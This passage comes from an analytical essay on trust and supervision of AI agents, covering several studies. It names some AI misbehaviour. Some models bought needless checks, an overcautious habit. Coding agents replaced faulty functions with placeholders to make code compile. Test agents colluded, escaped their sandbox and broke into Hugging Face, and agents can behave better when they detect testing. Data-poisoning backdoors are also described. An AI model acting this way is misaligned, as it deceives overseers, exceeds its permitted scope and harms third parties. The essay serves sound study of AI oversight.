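Chen considers whether the models only learned over several games that checks are expensive. If so, they would cut their checks by the same amount whatever D did. Opus doesn't fit this explanation, because it checked more in every pattern with a failure. Sonnet's total fits rather well, at 2.1 to 2.2 checks per game both with a reliable D and in four of the five failure patterns. The total rose clearly only when D failed after three good games. D's record mainly affected which agent Sonnet checked.

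Two failures in a row at the start drew more suspicion than failures in games 1 and 5. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at D in the first case and 24% in the second, though it made about the same number of checks in both. Taddeo's success ratio would be the same for both records. Under Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor, the scattered failures would count more heavily, because the second one is more recent. Chen suggests that the agents remember a story, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story about an unreliable teammate.

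Opus's results support this explanation only in part. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D than when the failures were scattered. Including the three games before D failed lowers that share, but even in the last three games it was only 39%, compared with 55% when D had failed in games 1 and 2. How early D fails may matter as much as whether its failures are clustered.

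A good start did not always protect D from scrutiny either. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks in the last three games at D if D had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 82% if it had failed in games 1 and 2. For Gemini Pro, the shares were 43% and 21%. Opus, by contrast, was more lenient when D failed after a good start.

All this extra checking declined as D kept giving correct answers, but for most models it did not fall within the eleven games to the level seen when D was reliable throughout. The agents withdrew trust faster than they restored it. Restoring trust slowly could not deter D from failing, because D follows its script whether or not anyone checks it. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how the models would fare against an exploiter that waits for the checks to stop.

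### Whether trust raised the scores

Chen concludes that models that form trust check less, decide faster and score higher. The table orders the models by their score when D is reliable. The average over the five failure patterns was calculated from the published scores, and the last two columns also cover those patterns.

| Model | Checks per game, reliable D | Score, reliable D | Average score, failure patterns | Agents that survived a game | Deaths because nobody volunteered |
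|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.42 | 3.80 | 2.90 | 84.4% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 3.79 | 2.18 | 74.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.15 | 3.44 | 2.29 | 74.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.33 | 3.39 | 2.64 | 83.6% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.20 | 3.08 | 2.64 | 83.4% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.69 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 43.8% | 99% |

GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition and Gemini Flash the lowest. When D was reliable, the fewer checks a model made, the higher it scored. The scores did not follow the reduction in checks, which is Chen's measure of trust. Opus reduced its checks the most, by 3.53 per game, but came fourth. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust by this measure, because it made few checks even among strangers and so had few to cut. It still scored higher than Opus and Sonnet, which formed a lot of trust.

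For five of the models, the cost of the checks explains much of the difference. Three agents split this cost, so Sonnet's 2.20 checks cost each of them about 0.73 of its four coins, and GPT-5.1's 0.42 checks cost each 0.14. A model that never checked anyone would also save these coins, as long as D stayed reliable.

Gemini Flash lost more than the coins it spent on checks. If all its agents had escaped, each would have kept about 2.1 coins, but the average score was only 0.86. The failure patterns show that more than half of its agents died in each game, nearly all because nobody volunteered. Chen takes this as a warning against rules that make agents check each other as much as possible.

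The warning depends on the game's penalties. In the failure patterns, wrong passwords killed about 5% of GPT-5.1's agents per game, but only about 0.6% of Gemini Flash's. Flash volunteered half as often, which explains part of the gap, but its caution also protected it from wrong answers. Its agents died from delay instead, because the game kills an agent in every round without a volunteer. If the game had allowed unlimited time and killed the whole team for one wrong password, Flash might well have done better than GPT-5.1. The purchasing agent's situation is closer to that game, because a late payment usually costs a company less than a payment to the wrong account.

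The trusting models also differed in how well they did when D failed. Gemini Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 with a reliable D, but when D failed in games 1 and 5, its score fell to 1.86, the lowest of any model except Flash, while Sonnet scored 2.70. Chen concludes that no single trust policy is best and that operators should choose a model based on how often they expect failures. The advice is sensible, but these scores are a weak basis for choosing between particular models. Flash scored lower with a reliable D than with one that failed in the first game, which is hard to explain except by chance.

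### How many checks would have been right

Chen's measure records how willing a model is to trust a teammate, whether or not the teammate deserves it. Even if D had been due to fail in a further game after the last one, the same drop in checks would have counted as the same amount of trust. The study also doesn't calculate how many checks an ideal player would have made, so it can't show whether GPT-5.1 checked too little after a failure.

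In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested newer models on 324 short problems for which they could calculate the best choice. The instructions tell the model how often its partner succeeds and what every option costs, and the model makes three decisions in a row.

In one problem, the partner is good at a kind of job with probability 0.7. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good rises to

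0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875.

The partner's software then changes. With probability 0.4, the change makes the partner good or weak at random, and otherwise it has no effect. The probability that the partner is good is now

0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725,

and its chance of success at the final job is 0.735. Failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected loss of 3.18, while a guaranteed backup costs 3.5. The model should delegate. If the first job had failed, the expected loss would be 5.88 and the backup would be better. An old result can thus still decide the matter after an update, provided the trustor knows how likely the update was to change anything. Owners of real payment agents rarely publish that number.

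GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made all three decisions correctly in 97% of the problems, and the weakest of the seven models did so in 57%. Many of the mistakes were needless checks. In one group of 74 problems, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, and in 32 of them the best choice was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. GPT-5.6 Sol bought none, while the other six models bought 108 between them. Of those 108 tests, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have led to a better decision later.

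Some models also skipped tests worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 problems where a test was the best choice. Chu and Huang conclude that you can't tell from the number of checks alone whether a model's trust is well judged. This is a fair objection to rating models by Chen's measure, though Chen also says the goal is calibration, not maximum suspicion.

The needless tests are consistent with Chen's main finding because the models bought them before seeing the partner do anything, and Chen's models also checked most among strangers. Chu and Huang separately tested how the models responded to a partner's record, using 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner. Four models changed their choice exactly when they should have, but only GPT-5.6 Sol also picked the best option every time. After a success in one pair, Claude Sonnet 5 moved to a more protective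 contract than it needed, and after a failure it moved to an even more protective one.

An agent can also learn about a partner without a separate check, by dividing the work so that the result shows who did well. In one problem, the model plans a route with two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 compared with 1.860). But the model then learns only that at least one route worked, and its expected total cost over three rounds is 9.282 instead of 8.681. Sonnet reserved both routes in 14 of 15 problems of this kind. When a similar problem offered the information as an audit with a price, Sonnet bought it every time.

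Poor estimates of the partner's reliability explain only some of the mistakes. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities in 24 of the problems, Haiku corrected six decisions but got five others wrong that it had previously got right. Their problems are simpler than most delegation, since the model is given all the odds and costs and makes only three decisions. Each model attempted each problem once, so the study does not show how much its choices would vary across repeated attempts.

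### Agents that check too little

Other experiments have found the opposite fault. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small language models the answers of two peers, one of which had been right on five earlier questions and the other wrong. They then swapped the roles, so that the peer with the good record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the swap. But when one small model could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly on programming problems, so it was making little use of the record. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 49% on mathematics and 32% on programming, so it was not checking their answers very well either.

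Larger models identified the reliable peer from its record more than 85% of the time, consistent with Chen's finding that the smaller models made less use of a teammate's history. Zhou and colleagues improved most models' answers by having them assess the peers' records before seeing the new question. This also made the models more dependent on the records, and so more prone to error when a trusted peer changed. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the peers' roles were swapped.

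Some agents can recognise bad advice and still follow it. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes agents that received helpful or malicious advice during a task. When the researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave malicious advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice 0.54. Yet malicious advice could sway the same models when nobody asked for a rating. The paper attributes this to naive trust. These agents could already evaluate the advice, but they needed a reason to do so.

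In practical work, an agent may have no way to check a teammate's claims. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to add two features to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and could send messages to the other. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents broke promises and made claims about their code that their partners could not verify.

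## Coding agents: how people reduce supervision in daily use

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Programmers delegate work to these agents every day and have to decide how much of it to watch. Researchers can use records of these decisions to find out whether less supervision saves effort in real work.

### From approving each action to reviewing finished code

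Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. This let the user stop a harmful action before it happened, but the user could not start a large task and leave it unattended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that people who click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A user can also let the agent run, watch its progress and interrupt when something looks wrong. In auto mode, software approves or blocks each action. Users can also turn off all permission requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

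Some programmers ignore the agent's steps and review only the code it produces. Software teams have long reviewed human colleagues' work this way. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before somebody merges it into the main program. The reviewer can reject bad code before anyone uses it, but the review comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong files on the programmer's computer.

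### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people gain experience. It combined records of Claude Code sessions with a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

People who had used Claude Code in fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

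Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to intervening when the agent goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence because an agent that runs without permission requests may do more in each turn. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns with 10 actions each, and experienced users interrupt 9% of turns with 30 actions each. New users then interrupt once every 200 actions, and experienced users once every 333.

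Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that the experienced group contains only heavy users. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such people may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and the figures therefore do not show that experience made anyone more trusting. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting.

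Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the models also improved during those months, and a better agent needs less correction even when people watch it just as closely.

People had some involvement in 87% of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. People therefore supervised less where a mistake was probably harder to spot. Most actions seem to have been low-stakes, since only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

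Anthropic's usage data cannot show how much supervision remains. The records show that a user approved an action, but not whether the user read it first. Anthropic also does not see when a customer's staff review an agent's work in another program. It used Claude to classify the sessions and actions, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from checking the underlying records by hand. The data cover only Anthropic's models, and the company earns money when people use its agents more.

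*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, supports part of Anthropic's account. Even people who left all the coding to the agent often objected to what it did. But their code introduced more security vulnerabilities, with 0.47 per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote code together and 0.12 when people worked alone. People may choose different projects for this style of work, so weaker supervision may not explain the difference.

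An agent can take over some of the supervision by stopping to ask when it is unsure, though it won't ask about mistakes it hasn't noticed. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

### When software does the approving

In August 2026, auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. A better test is how many dangerous requests they refuse.

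In one such test, summarised by the software vendor Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's software blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the earlier rule for when supervision is worthwhile, q was the chance that supervision repairs a fault. By this test, q was about 0.14 for people and 0.89 for the software, which also took none of the user's time.

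If real users are as inattentive as the testers, automatic approval makes supervision better at stopping dangerous commands. It still let 116 of them through, and the summary does not include how often it blocked harmless ones. A safe command can also be a poor way to do the job, and people seem to pay more attention to this when they can judge the work as a whole. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work.

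More automatic approval can therefore mean a different kind of supervision, in which software checks for danger while people judge the plan and the result. But the change of default makes trust harder to measure, because a session may now run with automatic approval only because the user never opened the settings. Until August, users had to choose it.

Anthropic also claims that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. But people who produce a lot of code have the most to gain from turning off permission requests, so they may have shipped more even before using auto mode. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of the work that other people have to do afterwards.

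### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed that work at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

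The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may explain part of this increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

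Even that figure is uncertain. Two methods that compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either result. He and his colleagues think these methods underestimate a gain that grows with use. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

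The company's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

| | Before | April 2026 |
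|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing in total than before, but they reviewed a smaller share of the code. The company saved effort only compared with reviewing all the new code as thoroughly as the old. The amount of code no person had reviewed grew about ninefold.

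Skipping human review saved time. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first change to merge before the increase, 114 at the peak, and still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell in 2026 because more pull requests skipped human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They call the share of pull requests that were merged essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature.

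These measures are a limited substitute for supervision. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and a team that reads less of its code may notice fewer faults. The data also do not include service failures or show whether the code has become harder to maintain. The cost of the tools is clearer, with spending on Claude Code rising from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request.

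Public projects show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and finds that human comments per thousand lines fell in all kinds of pull requests. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to receive a human review. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

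In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agents' pull requests to popular projects had no recorded review, although someone may have read them without leaving a comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from all five agents it examined were merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five also received more comments. Agents may get simpler tasks, so faster merging does not necessarily mean that people paid less attention.

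*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI on open-source projects, 79% of their merged pull requests had no review or comment from anyone else. Projects accepted work from people with little stake in the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from core members. This does not fit Taddeo's model, under which contributors with the best records would get less review. Reviewers may have been relying on the AI or simply had too much to read.

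### Why more code need not mean more software

A pull request is only a step towards software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work on their own.

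| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release.

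Suppose a new feature takes a developer ten hours: four for writing code, three for review, and three for testing and release. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, that task becomes four times as fast, but the whole feature still takes seven hours. The developer can therefore finish only 43% more features in the same time. If the agent's code is longer and review takes five hours instead of three, the gain shrinks to 11%.

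Demirer and colleagues use a production function in which code and human effort can partly replace each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In a simplified version with one step and equal weights, output is

Y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the amount of code and h is the human effort that follows. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If both start at 1 and the amount of code doubles, output rises by only 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%. If human effort doubled as well, output would double too.

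Dropping supervision would loosen this limit if the skipped work was unnecessary. Otherwise, it only passes the resulting problems on to whoever uses the software. Release data provide little evidence that the work was unnecessary. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. Counting releases also misses any growth in what each release contains.

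Most of these gains come from delegating the writing of code and would exist even if developers watched every step. Demirer and colleagues come closest to measuring unsupervised work when they estimate the effect of adding agents that work on their own. These agents raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, an increase of about 17%. That gain is useful but well below the headline figure of 180%, and it is measured before anyone has reviewed the code.

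### The port of Bun

Tests can take over some of the work from human reviewers. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used coding agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, can reject many memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, through about 50 automated workflows that he supervised. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an Anthropic model that was not yet public.

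The agents had no track record to justify trusting them with this job, and at first he did not expect them to succeed. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. In the full run, one agent translated each file and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing agents saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Another agent then corrected the mistakes.

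At peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished pull request added just over a million lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would have needed 2,000 hours to read it once, about a year of full-time work. Sumner read many parts but relied mainly on automated checks.

The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents then fixed. The translation then had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which has more than 60,000 tests and almost 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux. These tests were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked on both the old program and the new one. Sumner merged the translation only after all the tests had passed on every supported system.

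A passing test is good evidence only if the agents have not tampered with it. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they were running. He had reason to check, because when he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

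Sumner had stopped checking every change, but he still monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed the agents' instructions when the process went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to interfere with each other's unfinished changes. He stopped them and banned the commands responsible. Tests on the finished program could not have prevented the interference.

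Sumner puts the cost of the AI model at about $165,000, which leaves out his own time and all the work after the translation was merged. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work by hand. But he also says his team would never have spent that year and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so the agents did more to make a new project possible than to save labour. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) found traces of it in his own installed copy. Bun's official release was still pending on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge.

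By then, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the Zig program updated a list inside a check that always ran. Rust runs the equivalent check in the version for developers but leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the list wasn't updated there and the program failed.

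In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Large projects reached the new limit, which exposed a mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have found no difference there. The reviewing agents were also copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared its misunderstandings of the two languages.

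After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuously feeding unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July, this testing had run those parts 100 billion times and led to about 15 more pull requests, which people reviewed.

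## Cyber-security: the case for continued monitoring and the July 2026 break-in

The tests on Bun looked for accidental mistakes, but in cyber-security an attacker may be trying to cause a fault and hide it. *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) therefore argues that trust in AI is unwarranted in this field.

Taddeo and colleagues still want organisations to use AI for security work. It can keep a network running despite faulty inputs, respond to attacks without waiting for a person, and pick out unusual activity. But they want the people who delegate this work to keep some control over how the AI does it, including the power to stop it. They call this reliance and contrast it with trust, which they define as delegation with little or no control. Their use of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one, which does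 not require any control.

### Why a perfect record proves little

An attacker can change how an AI system behaves by tampering with the data it learns from. In one study that Taddeo and colleagues cite, adding 8% erroneous data to a system that sets drug doses could change the doses of half the patients by 75%. In another, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed limit signs. The system then misread any stop sign that had the sticker. Security researchers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor. The system can build up a perfect record because it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, in this case the sticker.

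By the earlier calculation, about 13,500 payments without a failure would justify leaving high-stakes payments unsupervised. That calculation assumes that later payments resemble the recorded ones. Suppose an attacker has altered the payment agent so that it sends the money to the attacker's account whenever an invoice contains a certain reference number. If none of the 13,500 invoices contained that number, the record looks the same as an unaltered agent's. The attacker can then wait until the account the agent pays from holds a lot of money, and send an invoice with that number.

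More testing does not solve the problem, because nobody can try every input. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 237 digits. Taddeo and colleagues add that a skilful attack may change the system's behaviour so slightly that nobody notices the attack while it is under way. It is also hard to tell from a neural network's internals why it produced a particular result.

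Much of this argument applies to people too. A bank clerk with a spotless record may have taken a bribe yesterday, so banks keep auditing their clerks. Taddeo and colleagues want roughly the same for AI.

### Three recommendations and what they cost

Many organisations build and train AI on rented computing services, and a breach at the provider could expose both the model and its training data. Taddeo and colleagues therefore recommend that suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure develop their models in-house and collect, check and store the data themselves. This would prevent many attacks over the internet, but it gives up the savings from outsourcing, and a dishonest employee could still corrupt the data.

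They also recommend adversarial training, in which one AI system attacks another so that the developers find weaknesses and the second system learns to withstand attacks. The training is only as good as the attacking system, so they want standards to specify how sophisticated that system must be, which would require developers to build it as well as the product.

Their remaining recommendation, constant monitoring, gives up the saving that Taddeo attributed to trust in 2010. The supplier runs an identical copy of the system in controlled conditions and regularly attacks it to learn how a healthy system behaves. It compares the working system with this copy, and any difference above a set limit triggers an alert. The supplier has to pay for the second system, the simulated attacks, and people to investigate the alerts.

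With a strict limit, those investigations could take a lot of time. Suppose the system makes a million decisions a day and differs harmlessly from the copy in one of every 10,000. A limit of zero would then cause 100 false alarms a day, which would take nearly 17 hours to investigate at ten minutes each. Taddeo and colleagues expect harmless differences to be rare in systems that follow their first two recommendations, so even a limit of zero might be practical. They offer no measurements to support this.

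The copy also has a weakness that they do not discuss. If the attacker planted a backdoor before the supplier made the copy, the copy contains it too. When both systems receive the trigger, they misbehave in the same way and the comparison does not detect the backdoor. When only the working system receives it, the two behave differently, but systems that receive different inputs also differ for harmless reasons.

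Taddeo and colleagues accept that their recommendations may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products, and expect small and medium-sized companies to adopt only some of them. They want full compliance in national security and defence, where a successful attack would do the most harm.

### Whether the 2019 argument changes the 2010 model

The 2019 paper keeps the 2010 definition of trustworthiness and holds that trust is unjustified when the probability of good behaviour is too low or impossible to assess. In this respect it applies the 2010 trust threshold, and it finds that AI for cyber-security does not meet it. Taddeo's later chapter *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also draws on her earlier work to examine how far trust in such systems is justified.

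In the 2010 model, a high enough success ratio made an agent trustworthy. In the 2019 paper, however, an agent with a long and perfect record can still be impossible to assess, because the record cannot rule out a hidden attack. This revision is hard to confine to cyber-security, because a payment agent reads invoices from strangers, any of whom might try to manipulate it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

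Taddeo and colleagues were worried about outsiders taking control of an AI system. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI that no outsider had tampered with broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to get into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof, and the instructions ruled out any other route. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. It intended each agent to work in a sealed environment, without contact with the other agents or direct access to the internet. The agents could get the software they needed from an internal service.

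Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave one another messages through the internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

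The table combines OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings with the dates of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages through the internal service |
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test and advise that it need not stop |
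| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline after finding that agents have gained control of it |
| 7 July | Cyber-security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to an ExploitGym test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
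| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI concludes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) described the motive similarly before METR published its findings, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

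METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the required data without solving their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find clues in records of other test runs at Hugging Face. Many were confident that their own tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no genuine solution to steal. The agents may also have wanted to steal solutions, but hiding these better would do little to stop agents that were looking for information about the scorer.

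The scorer did not make this second check, so an agent could have handed in the data and passed. The prospect of being checked is supposed to deter misconduct, but here it led the agents to look for ways around the check, and the break-in was one result.

METR based its interpretation on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important without saying so. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). If each had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or 65,000 hours in total.

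METR therefore had to delegate much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not check everything the agents produced and cannot rule out that they misled it.

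### Conduct, containment and noticing

The agents' conduct was at fault because they knowingly went beyond their task. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

The agents also accepted work from others they had never dealt with. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents passed tasks on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originally came from this coordinator. In Taddeo's 2010 model, an agent without a track record gets no trust. These agents had no track record to show one another, but a shared interest in passing the test seems to have been enough for them to accept the work. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other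 agents, which may have made them more willing to treat these messages as instructions.

Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of conduct. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy it, submitted the copy and received a good score. A trustor who calculated a success ratio from such scores would count successful cheating as evidence of trustworthiness.

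Containment failed separately. Castelfranchi and Falcone pointed out that control in general requires trust in the means of control, and OpenAI could run the agents without trusting them only as long as it could trust the seal on their environment. In late June, agents gained control of the internal service, which was connected both to them and to the outside world. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, repaired the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests two days later. The agents found another weakness almost at once. OpenAI has since begun to add barriers that work independently, so that one unknown fault would not be enough to let an agent out.

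OpenAI also failed to notice in time what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, the monitoring software worked and people investigated, but they let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how important the messages between agents were. OpenAI did not intervene during the break-in. The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack had ended and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems.

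Hugging Face, which suffered the damage, noticed it largely with the help of its own AI, before the company that had delegated the work learned of it.

The reference copy that Taddeo and colleagues recommend might not have helped OpenAI much. It is meant to reveal when a system departs from its normal behaviour. A copy of the research model given the same impossible tasks and the same open route to other agents might well have behaved the same way, and comparing the two would then have shown no difference.

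### Observed and unobserved conduct

A trustor that plans to stop supervising an agent usually has to judge it by its observed work. If the agent can tell when it is being observed, that record may be too favourable. The July agents reasoned about what the scorer would examine. This is evidence that models can recognise a test, but not that they behave better during one.

An agent's ability to recognise tests could distort its record. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 5% of tasks when it thinks nobody is watching and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will exceed its permissions in only 0.5% of tests. A trustor that relied on these results would underestimate the rate of violations tenfold, and running more tests of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong figure.

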